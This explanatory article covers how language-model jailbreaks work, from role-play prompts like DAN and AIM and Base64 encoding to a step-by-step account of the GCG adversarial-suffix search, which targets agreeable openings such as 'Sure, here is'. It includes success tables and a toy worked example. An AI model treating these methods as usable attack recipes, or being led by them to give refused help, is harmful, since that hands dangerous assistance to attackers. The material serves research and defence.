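# Transferable adversarial suffixes and many-shot jailbreaking: what two attacks showed about weaknesses that language models share

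## How chatbots are trained to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons or writing malware. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developers trained it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, meaning that the attacker is the person using the system.

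In July 2023 researchers published an algorithm that automatically searches for strings of text that jailbreak a chatbot when added after a request. In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, which fills one long prompt with examples, sometimes hundreds, of a chatbot complying with harmful requests. Understanding either attack requires knowing how a language model chooses its words and how safety training changes the model.

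### Tokens and probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special stop token or the response reaches its length limit. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature makes it pick less likely tokens more often, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

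The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything that came before it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced the search algorithm, build their attack on this quantity:

p(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

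Suppose someone asks how to cook an egg, and the model gives "Boil" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "it" a probability of 0.4 after "Boil", and "gently" a probability of 0.1 after "Boil it". The three-token response "Boil it gently" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. This product shrinks quickly as responses get longer, so a response of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

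Researchers therefore work with the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which for the egg is 0.69 + 0.92 + 2.30 = 3.91 (using natural logarithms). A lower figure means a more likely response, and a response the model was certain to give would score zero. If a change to the prompt raised the probability of "gently" from 0.1 to 0.4, the probability of the response would rise to 0.08 and its negative log-likelihood would fall to 2.53. A jailbreak likewise changes the prompt to make compliance more likely and refusal less likely.

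Longer texts have larger totals, so it helps to divide by the number of tokens when comparing texts. The egg response averages 1.30 per token. Converting this average from a logarithm back into an ordinary number gives the perplexity, here about 3.7. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) uses perplexity to judge how unnatural a prompt looks.

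### Pretraining, safety training and what stays behind

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them, in most chatbots) that set the strength of the connections in its network. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A language model's task is to predict the next token. After each batch of text, the training software computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the prediction error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error.

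A chatbot starts as a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Much of its training text comes from the internet, which contains fraud scripts and information about weapons. Developers filter the data, but a good deal of this material gets through.

Further training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model conversations with good answers and adjust its weights to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to score responses by predicting these preferences, then adjust the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Safety training is the part of this process that makes a refusal the most probable response to a harmful request. A refusal is typically an apology followed by a statement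 that the model cannot help.

The chatbot's software places the user's request in a longer text that usually starts with the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, and ends with a marker where the assistant's answer should begin. The user controls only one part of this text, but the model receives all of it as a single sequence of tokens, so anything the user types can change how likely each possible answer is. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

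Safety training changes how a model tends to respond to a request, but it seems to leave most of the underlying knowledge in place. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work that likens it to a "wrapper" around capabilities the model still has. Some of the evidence comes from undoing safety training. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that further training brought the refusals of one of Meta's open models below 1% on two tests of harmful requests, with no apparent loss of general performance. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) notes that training on a small number of new examples can be enough to bring harmful abilities back. So few examples could hardly have taught the model the subject matter. Jailbreaks are more direct evidence because they don't change the model's weights, so any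 accurate harmful detail in the answer that was not in the prompt must come from what the model had already learned.

O'Brien and colleagues, whose work the same survey describes, limited what their models learned during pretraining. These models, with 6.9 billion weights, withstood 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Most chatbots, by contrast, have some knowledge of such material, and a learned tendency to refuse is the barrier between that knowledge and the user.

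### The context window and in-context learning

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The system prompt, the conversation so far and the response in progress all have to fit inside it. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that the context window was the only limit on the length of an attacker's prompt, and that it was already too large to restrict attackers much in practice.

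A model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and each worked example is called a shot. If a prompt lists "chien: dog", "cheval: horse" and "oiseau: bird" and ends with "chat:", a capable model will continue with "cat", even without an instruction to translate. The effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the context window.

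Examples in a prompt can also make a model refuse more often. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested this as a defence by putting one example of a harmful request and its refusal before each new request. For each model, they chose the example that worked best out of 220. The models refused more attacks, but the share of 100 harmless requests they answered fell from 68% to 47%, as judged by another language model. On attacks that weren't used to choose the example, the gain in safety was about as large as this loss in usefulness. If one example of refusal can make a model refuse this much more, examples of compliance might make it refuse less.

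### Who can see inside the model

Developers release models in two main ways. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run or alter them. With a closed model, users send prompts to the company's servers through a website or a programming interface and get text back.

An attacker's access to the model determines what they can compute. A white-box attacker has the weights and can calculate gradients. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but an attacker can use them to estimate how replacing one token in the prompt with another would change the negative log-likelihood of a chosen response. A black-box attacker sees only what the server returns. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for the cases in between. Even query access varies, since some services return token probabilities with the text and others do not.

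Anyone who holds an open model's weights could fine-tune its refusals away instead of using a jailbreak, as Jain and colleagues observe. White-box attacks on open models are still a concern because they may transfer, which means that an attack built on one model (the source) also works on another (the target) for which nobody optimized it. An attacker could then compute a jailbreak on an open model and use it against a closed one. A jailbreak is universal if it works on many different requests. An attack may be transferable without being universal, and the reverse is also possible.

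### How researchers score an attack

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. This rate depends on what counts as an answer. Zou and colleagues counted a reasonable attempt at the task and accepted that this might take human judgement. But human annotators are slow and costly, and only 13 of the 76 papers reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used them.

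The automatic scoring method that takes the least computation is to search the response for stock refusal phrases. Wan and colleagues reproduce a list of 37, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "unethical". If a response contains none of them, the attack counts as a success. This method can mistake failed attacks for successes and successful attacks for failures. In one case a model agreed to a request for bomb-making instructions but then supplied a recipe for a sauce, which a list of refusal phrases isn't designed to catch. The list also includes "never" and "is not", so a fully harmful answer that uses those words is counted as a refusal. When *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared scoring methods on 100 labelled examples, phrase matching wrongly reported a jailbreak in 23% of the cases where there was none.

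The main alternative is a judge model, a second language model that receives the request, the response and written instructions for grading. Under StrongREJECT, a common set of instructions, the judge first decides whether the response is a refusal. A refusal scores zero. Otherwise, the judge rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is (s + c − 2) / 8. A response rated 4 and 3 gets 0.625. Studies often count anything above 0.5 as a success.

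These methods can disagree widely about the same text. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues released with their attack. One attack translated each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by phrase matching, but in only 4 according to a judge following StrongREJECT. The researchers then read the 50 replies from Vicuna, one of the three models, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Phrase matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no apology, even though it doesn't help with the request. The gap was smaller for adversarial suffixes, which scored 90% on Vicuna by phrase matching and 34% by the judge.

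Automatic judges also make mistakes. Mu (2026) compared six of them with human labels on 400 responses in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. The best agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, and StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time. Responses that are neither refusals nor clearly useful are harder to judge. On a second set with no refusals, about a third of the successes that one widely used judge reported were false. Older moderation filters can do worse. Wan and colleagues found one that flagged refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs.

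Old success rates based on refusal phrases are still useful evidence of which of two models is weaker, though they are less reliable evidence of how often either one gives real help. Helm and colleagues scored 79 models with both phrase matching and the judge. Phrase matching gave higher success rates but ranked the models in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.87). Its rankings of attacks are less dependable. The translation attack came first of eight by phrase matching and last by the judge, because it changed the style of the replies as well as their content.

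An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of tries. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance grows to about 60% over 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2, another of Meta's open models, without a jailbreak. With one response per request, the judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, while the researchers estimated about 42% from their own informal reading. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, draw ten responses to every prompt and record both the average and the highest score, since an attacker who can ask again needs only one answer that works.

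## Before July 2023: hand-written tricks, and a warning from image classifiers

### Role-play prompts and the race to block them

On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, users found several ways around its refusals. The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected them. People wrote these early jailbreaks by hand, in ordinary prose, and shared them on forums. In many of them, the user asked the chatbot to play a character who would answer anything. The best-known jailbreak, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), came from a 22-year-old student who posted it on Reddit that December.

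The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that within days some users found the prompt had stopped working and suspected that OpenAI had stepped in. They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023 asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough, and DAN 5.0 added a game in which the chatbot lost points for breaking character. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but its technology chief, Mira Murati, had said in December that the company was updating the model every week. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* likened the situation to an arms race. Fortune (2023) reported that by April there was a website for sharing such prompts, Jailbreak Chat.

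The updates did weaken particular prompts. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) tested a popular role-play prompt called AIM on a set of sensitive questions. With this prompt, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 78% of them and the June version 31%. The older GPT-3.5 barely improved, from 100% to 96%. In *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. But the success rate of a method that used the target model to write new prompts stayed above 80% on all three versions. Forum users were getting a similar result by writing new prompts by hand. According to *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), OpenAI had begun to block the older DAN prompts, but the newest one worked in all 200 attempts.

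Companies patched their models, but hardly anyone defended patching as a complete solution. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) collects several public statements from developers, all of which claimed progress without saying that patching would be enough. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Anthropic described Claude v1.3 as "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was encouraged by the alignment achieved so far and by the company's process for fixing issues. *All in How You Ask for It* comes closer to calling patching sufficient when it says that developers may easily block a hand-written prompt, for instance with a blacklist, but that claim covers only single prompts.

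Kevin Liu, who had gotten Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, told The Washington Post that many safeguards felt "a little tacked-on" to systems that still had hazardous capabilities.

### Small changes to images, and why they transfer

For about ten years, researchers had been studying a similar problem in image classifiers, networks that give a picture a label such as "dog" or "7". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and they called the results adversarial examples. The network labelled every altered picture in one set an ostrich, although a person could hardly see the changes.

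They then checked whether the changes would work on a different network. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained a network on each half, and altered a set of test images until the first network got all of them wrong. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of these, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the second network's error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size gave 2.7%. Because the two networks shared no training images, their shared weakness couldn't be due to quirks of one training set.

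Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker can raise every pixel that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. If the average size of a weight is m, the score changes by

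ε × m × n

With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score moves by about 0.8 for an image of 784 pixels and by 150 for one of 150,000. Each pixel changes by the same small amount in both images, but the larger image has many more pixels, and all the changes move the score in the same direction. Random changes would mostly cancel out. Neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but their designers make them behave in a nearly linear way because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues used this near-linearity to compute adversarial examples in one step from the gradient, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of these examples.

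The same idea could explain transfer. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one network's weights will roughly line up with another's. In one test, a deep network and a simple linear classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. The deep network and a much less linear type of network did so in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linearity explains a good part of transfer, but not all of it.

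They also tried adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data and keeps generating new ones as the network changes. This cut the error rate on adversarial examples made with one method of attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack systems without access to their internals. They sent 800 queries to image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a substitute model on the answers, and used the substitute to build adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%. Transfer rates varied much more in their laboratory tests. Between neural networks trained on separate data, at least 49% of adversarial examples transferred, but a neural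 network misclassified as few as 0.82% of those built on one other type of model.

These attacks succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a large study in which changes aimed at one particular wrong label rarely produced that label on another model. A jailbreak also needs a particular result, because the model has to comply and not just respond unusually. But the same review notes that the distinction between any wrong label and a particular one disappears when there are only two labels, and refusing or complying is close to a two-way choice. The image results therefore made transfer between chatbots plausible but did not show how often it would happen.

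### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples exploit real information in the data. They define a feature f as any number computed from an image x. If the correct label y is either +1 or −1, the feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the correct label. It is robust when the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst small change δ to each image:

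average of [ minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust. Ear shape might be a robust way to tell cats from dogs, while a faint pixel pattern that people can't see might predict the label well but be easy to reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns to use both.

To test this, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They picked a target class for each image and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that label. The classifier might now label a picture of a dog as a cat, although a person would still see a dog. The researchers put that picture in a new training set with the label "cat", so to a person the set looked full of mistakes. Then they trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

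With randomly chosen targets, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained classifier. If the changes had been meaningless noise, it could not have learned from them what real cats look like.

Another possible explanation was that the changes might have added faint visible traces of a cat to each picture, and one follow-up analysis did find a small effect of this kind. A second version of the experiment addressed this by using a fixed rule to choose the targets, such as turning every dog into a cat. Anything the classifier learned from the visible parts of these pictures would now lead it to the wrong answer on normal images, but it still got 43.7% of them right.

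In another experiment, the researchers built a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that was fairly resistant to attack. So the weakness comes partly from the data, and changing the data can reduce it without changing the training algorithm.

This account would explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two models that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same fragile features, and a change that reverses such a feature will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had made using ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples worked most often on the designs that learned most from these images. This result is suggestive, but five designs are too few to be conclusive.

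Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile features do not fully explain adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that did not transfer and from which a model could not learn to classify normal images. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already described a task in which two models trained on the same images were both vulnerable, but to different changes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, which would make them less alien than they appear.

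If Ilyas and colleagues are right, correcting a model's answer on one adversarial example does little good, because the model still relies on the feature that the example exploits. Removing the feature may reduce accuracy somewhat, though they also describe cases where a model can be fully accurate and fully robust. Zou and colleagues later pointed out that adversarial attacks were still widespread in computer vision, and cited this as a reason to look for alternatives to repairing language models after the fact.

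### From images to text

Text is harder to attack in this way because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a token slightly. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, got around this by using the gradient to estimate which replacement token would help most. They started with a filler word repeated several times, averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, swapped in the most promising tokens, and repeated the process. Because the search used many inputs at once, the resulting sequence, called a trigger, also worked on new inputs. Three words placed before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

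Some of these triggers transferred, and in one case the researchers could see why. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made the models label nearly every pair a contradiction. The trigger also worked on a model that had not been used to find it, whose accuracy on sentences that did follow fell from 90.88% to 0.5%. In the training data, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions. All the models had learned the same shortcut from the same data, much as Ilyas and colleagues proposed for images.

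On a reading task, triggers transferred less consistently and were harder to explain. A trigger for "who" questions worked 48.3% of the time on its source model and between 4.2% and 21.9% of the time on three others. Building the trigger on two source models at once raised that range to 7.3% to 33.5%. The researchers also found six tokens that led the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to produce explicitly racist text in 63% of samples. The same tokens did so in 58% of samples from a version three times the size. GPT-2 had no safety training, so there were no refusals to overcome.

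In June 2023, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried the best available text attacks on a chatbot trained to avoid harmful output. The attacks inserted up to 30 tokens into the user's message to make the model produce a specified toxic word or phrase. When the tokens came after the question, the stronger of the two attacks, ARCA, succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on Meta's LLaMA. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with this further training, it succeeded 8% of the time.

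The attacks' low success rate against Vicuna could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests that were certain to have a solution. They ran GPT-2 on enormous numbers of short token sequences and noted the ones that produced a very unlikely next token. Then they tested whether the attacks could find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA succeeded in 11.1% of these tests, and in only 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. An attack that misses so many known solutions can't show that a model is safe, so the low success rate was weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

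They also attacked models that accept images as well as text. An attacker can adjust pixels smoothly, and the attack made all four models tested produce toxic text every time. They conjectured that a better search over text would do the same to chatbots without image input. The image result could not prove this, because an attacker limited to real tokens has far fewer options. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published a stronger text search, GCG.

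### Two ways for safety training to fail

The same month, Wei and colleagues proposed that the hand-written jailbreaks worked because of two weaknesses in safety training, and they used those weaknesses to design new attacks.

They called one of these competing objectives. A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, but also to refuse some requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For instance, it can tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and in the text the model learned from, a refusal rarely comes after such an opening. This worked on GPT-4 for 22% of 32 harmful requests. When the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", the rate fell to 6%, a difference of about five requests. Neither version worked on Claude v1.3. Telling GPT-4 to avoid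 the usual language of refusal had a clearer effect. It worked for 25% of the requests, compared with none when the researchers reversed the instructions.

The other weakness is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request written in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When both the requests and the answers were encoded, the attack succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3.

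Combining several techniques worked much better, with success rates of 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks compared succeeded on each model. The researchers read the answers themselves and counted any on-topic response as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

Their results for Claude also show what patching can achieve. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. AIM worked 75% of the time on GPT-4 but never on Claude. Of the other role-play prompts they took from Jailbreak Chat, only one ever worked on Claude, 9% of the time. Claude even refused a harmless question inside a role-play prompt, but it remained vulnerable to the other kinds of attack.

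Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do. The reinforcement learning behind GPT-4 also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original predictions, and a larger model trained the same way faces the same conflict. Mismatched generalization could get worse, because a larger model understands more kinds of input that safety training hasn't covered. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't understand the Base64 requests, so they succeeded only 3% of the time, while GPT-4 could read them and often answered. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety measures need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

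The evidence for this argument is limited. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in more than size, and AIM worked better on the weaker GPT-3.5 (97%) than on GPT-4 (75%), so progress made models less vulnerable to some attacks and more vulnerable to others. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the models' training data and described their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and says that the reasons safeguards fail are not well understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

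### Four meanings of "systematic"

Wei and colleagues described jailbreaks as inherent to current training rather than as isolated faults. Such a claim can mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence.

- Every model has jailbreaks. This could be true even if each model needed its own, like the two image classifiers that were vulnerable to different changes.
- The same jailbreak works on many models. AIM's results on GPT-4 and Claude show that a prompt can be very effective on one chatbot and useless on another.
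- Success follows a predictable curve. If so, someone could measure an attack at a few prompt lengths, or with a few numbers of attempts, and forecast how well it would do with more. Wei and colleagues measured success rates for many attacks but did not look for a curve.
- More of the same safety training does not remove jailbreaks. Blocking an old DAN prompt says little about this, because the test is whether new attacks still work after the extra training. If they became steadily harder to find, this claim would be in trouble, even if every model still had a few.

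## July 2023: a search algorithm that writes the jailbreak

Zou and colleagues called their search Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Two of the six researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, had also worked on the June study by Carlini and colleagues. GCG starts with a request that a chatbot would refuse and looks for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that makes the chatbot comply when added after the unchanged request. The suffix often looks like nonsense, mixing word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. GCG is a white-box attack because it uses gradients.

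### Aiming for the first few words

The search tries to reduce a number called the loss. Zou and colleagues saw two problems with using the negative log-likelihood of a complete harmful answer as the loss. Most requests have many possible answers, and the model might be very unlikely to give the one the attacker picked. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work on many.

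GCG therefore aims only for an opening that agrees to the request. If the request were "Tell me how to cook an egg", the target would be "Sure, here is how to cook an egg", and the loss would be

loss = −log p(target opening | system prompt, request, suffix)

The attacker can change only the suffix.

The target repeats the request because a suffix could get the model to say "Sure" without complying. For example, the suffix could tell the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead, and the model might well answer "Sure" and tell one. Aiming for an opening also saves computation because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, a model can score a short, fixed opening in a single pass, whereas checking a whole answer requires generating it one token at a time.

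An opening is usually enough because safety training mainly changes how a response begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with and without safety training, measuring how much their next-token probabilities differed at each point in the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed much more in the first few tokens than later. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful responses from the safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%.

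Opening with a refusal has the opposite effect. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 test requests. When the researchers made it begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start by apologizing and declining don't go on to help.

Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train refusals. People who write example conversations have little reason to write one in which the assistant gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own responses, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could be penalized. So it gets little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer.

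An agreeable opening doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, though. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, Vicuna produced the insult the attack was meant to elicit, then said it was kidding and offered to help.

### Choosing 512 swaps out of 640,000

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens. The models they attacked have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, far too many to try. GCG starts with an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token at a time. Even this leaves 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps at each step (counting the tokens already in place). GCG tests only 512 of them, and uses the gradient to decide which ones are worth testing. Each step goes like this:

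1. Write each suffix token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. This is known as a one-hot vector. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each of these numbers rose slightly, so a single gradient computation gives a rough estimate for all 640,000 swaps.
2. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates. This leaves 5,120 swaps.
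3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute its actual loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss, and start again from there.

The fourth step is necessary because the estimates are good enough to produce a shortlist of swaps but too unreliable to pick the best one. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas a swap turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1.

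Zou and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps, or 256,000 tests in total, which is less than half the number needed to try every swap once. The search is still slow. *HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of 18 attacks on 33 models and defences, reports that GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights, using one Nvidia A100 chip.

The "coordinate" in the algorithm's name is a position in the suffix, and "greedy" means that the search takes the best available swap at each step without evaluating later ones. It may therefore miss a pair of swaps that would help only if made together. In the published version, the search keeps the best of the 512 even when it is slightly worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise.

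### A small example

Suppose the request is "Suggest a name for my cat" and the target opening is "Sure, here is a name for your cat". This opening is unlikely because the model usually replies with just a name. To keep the numbers small, suppose the vocabulary has only six tokens ("!", "please", "list", "river", "seven" and "lamp") and the suffix has three positions, which gives 18 possible swaps. The search shortlists two tokens for each position and tests three of the resulting six swaps. The losses in this example are invented.

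The suffix starts as "! ! !", with a loss of 6.0, which means the model assigns the target opening a probability of about 0.25%.

| Position | New token | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | please | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 | river | 5.1 | not tested |
| 2 | list | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 2 | please | 5.2 | not tested |
| 3 | seven | 5.0 | not tested |
| 3 | list | 5.3 | 5.4 |

According to the gradient, putting "please" in position 1 is the best swap, but it actually lowers the loss very little. Putting "list" in position 2 lowers the loss the most, so the suffix becomes "! list !".

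The search then computes a new gradient, because the effect of each token depends on the others. Suppose the next three swaps it tests have losses of 4.6, 5.2 and 3.7, and the last one puts "please" in position 3. The suffix is now "! list please", and the probability of the target opening has risen to about 2.5%. A step earlier, putting the same word in position 1 did almost nothing. If further steps brought the loss down to 0.2, the probability would be about 82%.

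### One suffix for many requests and models

A suffix found this way may work only for the cat question. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests, each with its own target opening, and look for a single suffix that makes the total small. Suppose one suffix has a loss of 0.5 on the cat question and 5.0 on the egg question, and another has a loss of 1.5 on both. The totals are 5.5 and 3.0, so the search selects the second suffix, even though the first works better on the cat question.

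The algorithm adds up the gradients too, after rescaling them so that no single request dominates the shortlist. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

The same search can target several models at once. It adds up their losses, so a swap has to lower the total. The gradients can be added directly only if the models divide text into the same tokens, as Vicuna and Guanaco, another chatbot based on LLaMA, do. The researchers combined these two models, and later tried suffixes fitted to several models on closed chatbots.

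Zou and colleagues also noticed, but did not measure, that suffixes fitted to more requests and models were more likely to have recognizable structure. One contained a clumsy but readable instruction to put "Sure" at the start. The search found roughly the same trick that people used in hand-written jailbreaks, although the loss doesn't reward readable text.

### Results on the models under attack

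To test the attack, the researchers created AdvBench. It contains 500 harmful strings, such as threats and false claims, averaging 16 tokens, which the attacker must make the model output exactly. It also contains about 500 harmful requests, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. The researchers wrote 100 of the strings and 50 of the requests. A version of Vicuna without refusals generated the rest from five examples at a time.

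They attacked Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For comparison, they ran AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, with the same suffix length, number of steps and number of tests per step. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: AutoPrompt | Llama 2: GCG | Llama 2: AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful strings, one search for each | 88 | 25 | 57 | 3 |
| Harmful requests, one suffix for each | 99 | 95 | 56 | 45 |
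| One suffix for 25 requests | 100 | 96 | 88 | 36 |
| The same suffix on 100 new requests | 98 | 98 | 84 | 35 |

The test that requires the model to output exact strings gives the clearest evidence that GCG is a better search method, because nobody has to judge whether the model complied. Two other methods, which work with continuous stand-ins for tokens and convert them back into real ones, didn't get the model to output any of the strings.

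On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did as well as GCG on new requests. Both methods aimed for the same agreeable openings, so for a weakly defended model, that target seems to have mattered more than GCG's improved search. The search made a large difference on Llama 2, where GCG's suffix worked on 84% of new requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%.

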